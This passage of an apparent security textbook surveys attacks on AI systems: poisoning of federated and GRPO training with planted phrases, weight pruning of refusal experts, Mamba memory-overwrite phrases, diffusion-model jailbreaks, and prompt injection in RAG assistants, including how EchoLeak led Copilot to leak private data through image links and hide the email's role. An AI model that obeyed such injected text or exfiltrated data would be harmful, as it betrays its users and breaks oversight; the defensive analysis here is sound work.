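| A | 1 | +7, +20 | 28 |
| B | 1 | −7, +4 | −2 |
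| C | −50 | −20, −4 | −74 |
| Sum | −48 | 0 | −48 |

The server gets the correct sum because the masks cancel, but it can't calculate the median of the true updates or tell who sent −50. (C's number still stands out here, but real protocols use masks large enough to make every message look random.) A robust rule has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *FORTA* (2025) calls this conflict a fundamental challenge.

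A partial solution is to use cryptography that lets the server calculate how far apart the updates are, and leave out the outliers, without seeing the updates themselves. However, *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a scheme built on a variant of Krum leaks these distances to the server, which could show which hospitals have similar patients. The cryptography also works with whole numbers in a fixed range. Widening that range reduces the risk of errors but takes more computing resources.

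Other designs divide the work between two servers, neither of which can recover an update alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes some in which privacy depends on the two servers never colluding. Ten competing banks may find it harder to agree on two operators they all trust not to collude than to work out the mathematics.

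A third approach is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a result. The clients or the server clip the updates and add random noise. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* combines differential privacy with a trimmed mean for banks and hospitals. Noise usually lowers accuracy. If the clients add it themselves, it also increases the spread of honest updates, which makes the "A Little is Enough" attack more effective.

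The clients may also want proof that the server added up the updates correctly. *PRoVeFL* (2026) aims to provide this proof along with privacy and robustness, and notes that earlier methods that combine privacy and robustness often need a lot of computing and communication or rely on weaker trust assumptions. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports a private scheme that was about as robust as its baselines on a standard image dataset, whether the clients' data differed a little or a lot. An organisation choosing between these designs first has to decide whether it is more worried about the server or the other clients.

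### Reinforcement learning with shared answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and learns from a reward. For language models, the reward is often based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can plant a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the finished model answer any harmful request.

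A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), usually replaces the raters with a fixed rule. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the rule checks, for example, whether the final number is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes GRPO as essentially immune to poisoned preference labels, provided a trusted party runs the whole training process.

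*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) examines what happens without that condition. In its setting, many computers write answers, share them and train on the whole collection. Sharing takes little bandwidth because the computers send only text, but anyone who contributes answers is adding to the data the others train on.

GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly the model learns to repeat or avoid it:

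*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to that question. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so *μ* and *σ* are both 0.5 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. An attacker who adds a phrase to the reasoning in a correct solution therefore still earns a reward of 1, and the other models learn the phrase along with the mathematics.

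The main experiments used four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them malicious. The table shows what the three honest models learned within 100 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Planted behaviour | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| Adding "Hail to the Thief" to the reasoning | Almost 100% success after as few as 40 rounds |
| Treating 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% success |
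| Loading the attacker's software library in programs | Over 50% success |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a participant checks how probable a shared answer is under its own model, which mainly helps when everyone runs the same model. In the second, the participant has another language model judge the answer. These defences stopped the first three attacks but not the fourth, because an honest participant may also produce a long correct answer. Limiting answer length helps, but the right limit depends on the task.

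The robust aggregation rules for federated learning would help little here, because the participants exchange no updates to average. The attack also doesn't require anyone to alter the reward rule, which works as intended but checks only the format and the final answer.

### Predictive AI, generative AI and agents

The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy treats predictive and generative AI separately. For that edition, NIST restructured the generative part and added an index that numbers the attacks. Some attacks have several numbers because the index sorts them by goal. A client that sends −50 to ruin a federated model falls under NISTAML.011, for availability, while one that sends a backdoor falls under NISTAML.026, for integrity.

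The generative part adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model. It also adds a capability, resource control, which is the ability to change the documents or web pages a model reads while in use. The index lists prompt injection only in the generative part and evasion only in the predictive part.

This division doesn't always match how people use models. If the online shop replaced its fraud model with a language model that reads each order, an attacker could search for an order that the model scores wrongly or put instructions to the model in the delivery notes. The shop's analyst would need both halves of the taxonomy. The index also lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although the attack applies to generative AI too, as described in the text. An analyst of a generative system who relied on the index could miss it.

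The 2025 edition covers agents in less than a page, and its closest index entry is "compromising connected resources". The November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102 E2026, concentrates on them. According to NIST, the draft adds a separate index for attacks on agents alongside the general one, and still arranges attacks by learning method, lifecycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the entries may change before the final version.

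## Four language model architectures compared: dense, mixture-of-experts, state space and diffusion

Suppose the online shop wants a language model to answer customers' emails. The model receives the shop's instructions, which include a rule never to promise a refund above £50, followed by the customer's email, and writes a reply. The shop could use any of four network designs for this. Its data flow diagram would look the same each time, with one box labelled "language model", but the design inside the box affects which attacks work. (Architecture here means the design of a single network, as opposed to how a team connects several agents.)

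The dense transformer is the usual starting point. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. "Dense" means that the model uses every parameter of those networks for every token. The model writes its reply from left to right, one token at a time.

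Because attention gives the model access to every earlier token, the refund rule is still available after a long email. The model may break the rule anyway if the email contains a prompt injection, so for all four designs the analyst has to ask who wrote each part of the input. The other three designs each avoid some of the dense transformer's computation, but the analyst has to ask a further question specific to each.

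### Mixture of experts: which parts of the model refuse?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of the feed-forward networks with sets of parallel networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts from each set, typically between two and eight. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Many recent open models, including Llama 4 and Kimi K2, also have shared experts, which process every token.

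Developers train mixture-of-experts models to refuse harmful requests. If the refusals depend on parameters in a few routed experts, the model might answer a harmful request that the router sends to other experts. The analyst therefore has to check whether safe behaviour depends on which experts the router chooses.

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, consider three attackers with increasing privileges:

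- A prompt attacker can only send text to the model, like the shop's customers.
- A training attacker has a copy of the model and trains it further, in this test on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers.
- A weight attacker edits the stored parameters and switches off neurons that seem to matter for refusals, which takes less computing power than training.

Their defence, SEAL, trains an add-on to the shared experts, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers that people have rated. The add-on amounts to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. An attacker who misleads the router still cannot avoid the shared experts. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, first without SEAL, then with it. The last column combines plain harmful requests with the most effective of several ways to switch off neurons in the routed experts.

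| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | After harmful training | Routed neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (14B) | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
| DeepSeek (16B) | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM (30B) | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

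Without defenses, switching off routed neurons raised GLM's compliance with plain requests from 20.7% to 48.0%, while the same attack on its shared experts lowered it to 14.3%. GLM's refusals evidently depend a good deal on its routed experts. Qwen3.5's compliance, also measured without defenses, hardly changed.

With SEAL, however, Qwen3.5 became more vulnerable to the loss of routed neurons. Meng and colleagues suggest that training the shared expert may have disturbed the routing, and that this expert is too small to compensate, with 512 neurons against 5,632 in Qwen1.5. When the attacker also used jailbreak prompts, the defence raised GLM's compliance rate from 58.2% to 62.1%. A team that adopts SEAL should repeat the pruning tests on its own model. It should also expect little protection from an attacker who trains the model, since such attackers still got the defended models to comply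 47% to 87% of the time. If the undefended version of a model is already public, an attacker can download that instead.

After Meng and colleagues trained selected routed experts as well as the shared ones, Qwen1.5 complied with 4.8% of plain harmful requests under a pruning attack. This is the lowest figure in the abstract, and it comes from that model alone. With jailbreak prompts, the same model complied 48.1% of the time under the same attack.

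### State space models: can an email erase the instructions?

A state space model such as Mamba has no attention. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after every token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *h* is the memory and *x* is the current token. *A* determines how much of the old memory is kept, and *B* determines how much of the token is added. Mamba calculates both from the token, so it can keep a name in memory and discard filler words. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length.

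In this design, the customer's words also influence how much the model forgets. If ten tokens each preserve 98% of the memory, about 82% of the refund rule's trace survives. If each preserves only 30%, about 0.0006% survives, and the model cannot reread the rule. The analyst should ask whether an outsider's text can overwrite the memory, and which instructions the model would lose.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested this with 120 summaries of research papers. A model read one summary, then a short disruptive phrase, then six unrelated summaries, and answered true-or-false questions about the first summary. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect score. The last column averages the results for seven phrases.

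| Model | Design | No phrase | With a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State space | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Dense transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Dense transformer, trained to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, mostly Mamba blocks with some attention | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba's score fell by more than 60%. Over all versions of the test, five of the seven phrases significantly reduced its accuracy, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Following an instruction to forget cannot explain all of this drop, because a phrase claiming that the model would keep the information reduced accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a near-identical phrase claiming that the model would delete it. The original phrases affected a later version, Mamba-2, less, but a targeted search found others that reduced its accuracy to chance.

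The evidence on hybrids is weaker. An automated search found one string that made Jamba collapse, but the string contained a special end-of-text marker and also made Pythia, a pure transformer, collapse. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this probably reflects a broader failure.

In tests of prompt injection, adding a disruptive prefix raised the success rate against Jamba from 49% to 74%. Against two Llama transformers, the rate rose from 40% to 51% for the model with 8 billion parameters and fell from 27% to 17% for the one with 70 billion. One part of the prefix caused that fall. Another part, of the kind that caused most of the damage to Mamba, multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. Memory overwriting may contribute to Jamba's result, but these tests cannot separate it from ordinary prompt injection.

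The shop can partly remedy this by repeating the important instructions after the email. A reminder there raised Mamba's average score with a disruptive phrase from 0.09 to 0.17. Checking the refund amount with an ordinary program before the reply goes out would be safer, because the program doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### Detecting an overwritten memory

An operator can also monitor the memory directly. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tracks the spectral radius of *A*. In Mamba, this is the largest fraction that any part of the memory retains from one token to the next. In one experiment on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, an attack reduced this value from 0.98 to 0.32, and the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 20%.

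The full detector combines measurements from all 24 layers. It caught 245 of 250 attacks and raised 15 false alarms on 250 harmless texts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.961. Against an attacker who knew about the detector and imitated normal measurements, F1 fell to 0.842, and one attack in five got through. A simpler version that uses measurements from one layer raised false alarms on 67% of harmless texts. Only this simpler version was tried on larger pure Mamba models, where it did no better.

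Even the full detector could be hard to use. If 100 of the shop's next 100,000 emails are attacks, it would catch about 98 and raise about 6,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

The detector may partly have learned to spot shuffled text rather than attacks, because the harmless texts were Wikipedia sentences and the attacks were shuffled words. When Bonetto ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, a transformer, a control that used only the wording separated the two groups perfectly, so Bonetto draws no conclusion about architecture from that test.

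Le Mercier and colleagues describe a different detector, *CLASP* (2026), which uses signals from the model's internal blocks. It scored an F1 of 99.3% in tests on CVs, and 91.6% on attacks with an unfamiliar structure. Both detectors need access to the model's internals, so an organization that rents a model from a vendor would have to ask the vendor to run one.

### Diffusion models: do the old defences still apply?

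A diffusion language model starts with a reply that is all blanks. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and turns the rest back into blanks. Each prediction can use the text on both sides of the blank. Many of these models write in blocks, finishing one block this way before starting the next. According to *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026), using context on both sides and filling many positions in parallel make these models useful for editing and also cause their different safety behaviour.

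Most jailbreaks and defences are designed for models that generate text from left to right. The analyst should therefore check whether a control still works when text is generated in a different order, and whether outsiders can access the partly finished reply.

Some older attacks work less well on diffusion models. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that a standard automated attack succeeded 16% of the time on the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% on Llama-3-8B in another paper. They saw agreeable openings such as "Sure" appear in early steps and give way to refusals later. They explain this by assuming, without proof, that each step moves the reply closer to a safe one. The assumption fails for one kind of attack, which places a harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking task. This attack succeeded about 63% of the time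 on LLaDA and also worked on Google's Gemini Diffusion.

*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) stresses the opposite danger, that a harmful word kept at an early step shapes everything generated after it. The two accounts are compatible if the model can drop a tentative word but not one it has already kept. When Li and colleagues forced the word "Sorry" into a reply, inserting it earlier prevented more harmful answers.

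Their defence adds some randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep, mostly in the early steps. Making the choice completely random would reduce accuracy too much. On LLaDA, complete randomness lowered the success of one set of jailbreaks from 24% to 21%, but also lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics from 75% to 64%. The defence also checks the first block and rewrites part of it if the prompt seems to have distorted the model's response.

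In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report that DiffuGuard cut average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7%. The lower figure also required a safety reminder in the prompt; DiffuGuard alone cut the average to 27.8%. The table averages Li and colleagues' results over four models and separates the two attacks designed for diffusion models from the other four.

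| Defence | Four general attacks | Two attacks for diffusion models | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 96.8% | 47.9% |
| Filter that rejects odd-looking prompts | 19.3% | 87.0% | 41.9% |
| Safety reminder | 11.3% | 76.6% | 33.1% |
| DiffuGuard | 18.4% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| DiffuGuard and safety reminder | 8.0% | 27.9% | 14.7% |

The reminder, which researchers developed for left-to-right models, worked better than DiffuGuard against general attacks, but it reduced the success rate of one of the two specialised attacks only from 98.7% to 97.7%. A team that tested its defences only with older jailbreaks would overestimate them.

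However, the specialised attacks need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Alotaibi and Ahmed put this access in a separate category, where the attacker can influence the reply while the model is still writing it. The shop's customers don't have it if they can only send emails. They might gain it if the shop let them submit a half-completed reply for the model to finish, or failed to remove the symbol for a blank from their text. DiffuGuard's check also has a practical limit. It compares the full prompt with the bare request inside it, so a live service would first have to work out which part of the prompt is the request.

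### Which comparisons isolate the architecture

To show that an architecture causes a weakness, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in architecture. Most of the studies use small open models from different developers, which also differ in their data and safety training.

| Comparison | Held constant | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b | Size, training data, maximum input length, no fine-tuning | Pythia scores close to guessing, so it has little to lose |
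| Mamba-2.8b and SmolLM3-3B | Approximate size | Different data, and only SmolLM3 learned to follow instructions |
| Jamba and the Llama models | The injection tests | Different sizes, data and fine-tuning |
| LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B | The type of attack | Different training, and the Llama figure comes from another paper |
| Models with and without SEAL | Everything except the defence | No dense model for comparison |

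The comparison of Mamba with Pythia comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture. Pythia scored poorly, but SmolLM3 shows that a capable transformer can withstand the same phrases. It doesn't show that a capable Mamba model would fail, and Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of similar size that has been trained to follow instructions. They therefore base their claim about architecture on the mechanism. Because Mamba can't reread earlier text, they can reasonably claim that overwriting is possible, but the mechanism alone can't show how often an attack would succeed against a well-trained model.

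In the diffusion comparison by He and colleagues, LLaDA-1.5 had to fill its blanks from left to right, to make the test fairer. Its freedom to write in another order therefore cannot explain the 16% result, but repeated revision or differences in training could.

Experiments within a single model can isolate one part of a design. Changing how LLaDA chooses which predictions to keep doesn't change its parameters, so any difference in attack success comes from that choice. Meng and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen1.5. An add-on to three routed experts reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 22.2%, while a variant of SEAL on the shared experts, with about the same number of trainable parameters, reduced it to 13.1%. This is good evidence that shared experts are a better place for the defence in that model, but it doesn't show whether a dense model would have been safer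 to begin with.

A fair test would also need attacks that suit each architecture equally well. Diffusion models look safer when tested with older jailbreaks than with specialised ones, and Mamba-2 looked safer than it was when tested with the phrases that disrupted Mamba.

### Leaks between users of the same server

A model's architecture also affects what happens when many people use it at once. To save work, a server may cache intermediate results from recent requests and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. The shop benefits because every email comes with the same instructions. But if the vendor shares one cache among all its customers, a rival could send a guess at the shop's instructions and time the response. An unusually quick one would suggest the server had already processed that text for someone else.

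Servers combine requests from several users into a batch. In a dense transformer, other people's requests should affect only the speed of an answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. But some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each expert can accept per batch. If one user's tokens fill an expert, another user's tokens may go to a different expert or skip that step, which could change the answer. The router's choices can also leak information. Meng and colleagues cite an attack, MoEcho, that infers these choices from timing without access to the weights.

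The other designs change what the server has to protect. A state space model needs only its fixed-size memory to continue a conversation, so a server that failed to clear this memory between customers would pass a compressed record of one customer's email to the next. A diffusion model revises its reply repeatedly, so stored results go out of date and are harder to reuse exactly.

A diagram with a single box for the model shows none of this. An analyst can add the cache as a data store and the program that forms the batches as a process, with a trust boundary between one customer's data and another's. The analyst can then use STRIDE to look for information disclosure from the cache and tampering through the batch. A separate cache for each customer closes the timing leak between companies, but the server has to repeat more work. If the shop rents its model, it needs to ask the vendor whether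 customers share a cache and whether one customer's requests can change another's answers.

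## A document-reading assistant analysed with the OWASP lists

Suppose the online shop also gives its staff an assistant that uses their emails and files to answer questions. When an employee asks when the new shelves will arrive, the assistant answers from the supplier's last email. What the application puts in the prompt matters more here than the choice of model, because some of those emails and files come from strangers.

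### From a question to an answer

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has five steps, and the first takes place before anyone asks a question.

1. A program splits every email and file into passages. For each passage it calculates an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and stores it in an index.
2. The employee types a question in the browser, and the application calculates its embedding too.
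3. The application searches the index for the passages closest to the question.
4. It joins the shop's standing instructions, the question and those passages into one prompt and sends this to the model.
5. The model writes an answer, and the browser displays it with any links and images.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to illustrate the search. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and that of the supplier's email is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage, so an outsider could rank first by guessing the question and repeating its wording in an email. That email's embedding might be (0.8, 0.6), which would score 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

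On a data flow diagram, the analyst would draw a trust boundary between outside senders and the shop's mail store. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send text across this boundary, and step 4 may then put that text in the same prompt as the shop's instructions and private files. The prompt therefore contains a second trust boundary, but the diagram shows only a single arrow from the application to the model.

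### Why the boundary inside the prompt is hard to enforce

Parameterised queries prevent customer text from running as a database command by sending the command and the text separately. Language models have no equivalent. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a model only predicts the next token, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The centre considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

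Developers can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as information. This often helps, but the markers are also text, and the model may still follow instructions that appear between them. A filter cannot simply delete everything that looks like an instruction, because ordinary emails are full of instructions. If a supplier writes "please return the signed contract by Friday", a good summary has to mention the request, so the model must report it without acting on it.

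OWASP's newest list also covers instructions hidden in images and audio. An injection can outlast the conversation if the assistant saves it to memory, or if the email stays in the index and the assistant retrieves it again for a later question.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP (2026) published the newest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. This time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote determined three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter, according to two security vendors' summaries, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026).

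| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application can do more than its task requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Someone tampers with an outside model, dataset or add-on |
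| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data changes the model or what it reads |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Users run up costs, overload the service or copy the model through queries |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a credible but wrong answer |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users discover the standing instructions or tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the index or the similarity search |
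| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident count alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight it so hard that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because victims may also fail to notice an injection, or whoever records the incident may file it under its result, such as a data leak. Figures for attempted attacks would help to separate these explanations.

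With this weighting, an entry ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would have an average rank of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind an entry ranked second on both, which would average 2. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on information disclosure, which is second on the list. Prompt injection therefore probably stayed first because OWASP combined scores instead of ranks or made an allowance for successful defences.

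Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. It can happen without an attacker. For example, the assistant can get a delivery date wrong, and an employee can then promise that date to a customer.

### Five entries applied to the assistant

OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to assume it will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can then do. The other entries that matter most for the assistant are largely about those limits.

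Sensitive information can reach a colleague as well as an outsider. A warehouse worker who asks about pay rises might get an answer based on the manager's salary file. OWASP also counts logs, text sent to other tools and response times as channels for disclosure. If the shop logs every prompt, the log contains copies of private passages and needs the same protection as the originals.

The index creates risks even when no document contains an instruction. An attacker who copies it may be able to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings, so the shop should not treat them as anonymous. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that customers who share an index may be able to infer things about one another's documents despite login controls.

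Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend checking permissions before the search whenever possible. If the application instead retrieves the five closest passages and then removes four that the employee may not read, the employee gets a poor answer based on one passage. The employee may also guess from the missing material that the company has confidential files on the subject.

Unsafe output handling is less obvious because an answer looks like plain text. If the answer contains an image link, the browser sends the link's address to another server to request the image. That address can include words from a private file, so displaying the answer can send those words out of the company. The 2026 entry explicitly covers programs that fetch such links automatically.

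Excessive agency has three causes: unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too little supervision. The assistant would have all three if it could send email when it only needs to read it, used a database account that can delete records, and acted without anyone's approval. Removing these causes limits the damage from an injection, but data can still leak through the image route because the browser sends it.

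### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security used this route to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the shop's. They called the weakness EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), it exposed any data in Copilot's context, which can include the user's emails and the company files the user is allowed to open. The attacker needed no account and only had to send an email.

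The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything, although the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack then got past one safeguard after another.

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From the outside email into the prompt | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to a person |
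| From the email's text to the private data | The model's own judgement | Copilot followed the email and put private details in its answer |
| From the answer to the browser | A filter that removes outside links | The link had a form that the filter did not recognise |
| From the browser to the internet | A list of approved sites for loading images | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address for the browser |

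The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim saw at most what looked like a broken image.

The classifier, the link filter and the site list each looked for signs of an attack, such as suspicious wording or an unknown site, but none checked whether private data was leaving. The link filter and the site list also failed in conventional ways. Reddy and Gujral classify the misuse of the approved service partly as server-side request forgery, a familiar web weakness in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request. A web security specialist who knew little about language models might well have found this weakness.

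Microsoft began fixing the weakness in the spring and finished in May 2025. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the weakness on 11 June and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft gave the vulnerability a CVSS severity score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both ratings assume an easy attack over the network with a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and added a small loss of integrity. The change of scope alone would raise 7.5 to 8.6, so the two organisations disagreed mainly about whether the leak crossed a trust boundary.

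The same record shows that some vulnerability tools suit hosted services poorly. In November 2026, 18 months after the repair, an automated forecast still gave a 7% chance that someone would exploit the weakness within a month.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Willison (2025) instead describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant needs private data to be useful, so the shop would have to remove one of the other two to prevent such attacks.

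Blocking images in the browser would not always be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so it might never have appeared in the user's browser or in the records of their company's computers. OpenAI fixed the weakness in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against users.

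Keeping outside emails out of prompts that contain internal files would have stopped EchoLeak. But it would also prevent the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the contract, which is one of the more useful things it does.

### Using the list to review a system

A short ranked list is easy to explain to managers and suppliers. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. An appendix links the entries to nine other frameworks and taxonomies, including MITRE ATLAS, so a developer, an auditor and a customer can discuss the same risk under one name.

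However, the ranking summarises opinions and incidents from many organisations, and the order of risks may differ for a particular system. A team that worked down the list and ran out of time after the fifth entry would miss improper output handling, which is tenth. In EchoLeak, a better link filter or a stricter site list would have stopped the attack, and either was far easier to build than a model that never follows instructions in a hostile email.

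Like separate threat ratings, separate entries don't show how weaknesses combine. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak to five entries in the 2023 edition, and a team could review all five without noticing that one attack could combine them. None of the ten entries is devoted to missing records, although without a log of the retrieved passages nobody could tell which email had influenced an answer.

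A favourable test result may cover only part of the list. Respan, which sells such tests, points out that a tester who can only talk to an assistant can't check the supply chain or look for poisoned data, and recommends reporting those entries as untested. It also advises recording which edition of the list was used, because the numbering changes. For example, "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

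### STRIDE-AI for generative systems

A method published in May 2026 tries to turn lists like OWASP's into a complete review. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, use the same name as Mauri and Damiani's earlier method, but theirs is a separate design with six phases:

1. define the scope
2. find the assets
3. model the threats
4. assess the vulnerabilities
5. carry out test attacks
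6. report the results with repairs in order of priority

A web tool guides the reviewer through the phases and unlocks each one once the previous work is complete. It also selects checks from the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS to suit the type of model. For the third phase, the method redefines each STRIDE category.

| STRIDE category | Meaning in the 2026 method |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone imitates a trusted model service to collect users' prompts |
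| Tampering | Someone poisons the data or the model |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Someone recovers training data by questioning the model |
| Denial of service | Expensive inputs exhaust the system |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gets the model past its safety rules |

The narrower meanings are easier to apply to a model, but they don't cover all the data an assistant can leak. EchoLeak disclosed documents that Copilot had retrieved, not its training data, so a reviewer who followed the table literally would not find that leak under information disclosure. The tool's OWASP checks might still catch it.

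Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a test chatbot built with Llama-3-8B, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The review identified the emails as a critical entry point for attacks. The team then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and two reviewers judged the answers. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after the team stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the emails.

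| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split into fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Role play | 85% | 20% |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

This is a large improvement, but at least some of the published rates must be rounded, because each row represents 30 attempts and 85% of 30 is 25.5. Direct jailbreaks also succeeded much less often, even though they come from the user and not from an email, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't compare how well the chatbot handled ordinary emails before and after. The test used the same attacks both times, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the tags and writes an email to get around them.

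In one example, the chatbot replied that it had made a customer an administrator, and it printed a list of passwords. The paper doesn't mention any tool for changing accounts, so both the account change and the passwords may be fabricated. The test counted an attack as successful if the answer went outside the chatbot's task, revealed its instructions or contained prohibited content. This is a reasonable measure of whether the model followed the attacker's instructions, but it doesn't measure damage.

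The method multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. After the repairs, the risk fell from 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) to 2 × 5 = 10 (medium). The likelihood scale mainly reflects the skill and tools an attacker needs, which the repairs did not obviously change, so the lower score depends on the reviewers' judgement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different reviewers may give different scores, and plan a study with several reviewers.

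### Following the data and its origin

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose in their June 2026 survey that analysts treat weaknesses in language model systems as failures of information flow, provenance (the origin of data), privilege and state. OWASP's list gives a risk its name. The analyst still has to find out which boundary failed, what authority the model had and how the defences work together. For the shop's assistant, the four topics lead to these questions:

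- **Information flow:** Can words from a private file reach an outside server, directly or through another program?
- **Provenance:** Does the application still know that a passage came from a stranger after it has split, indexed and retrieved it?
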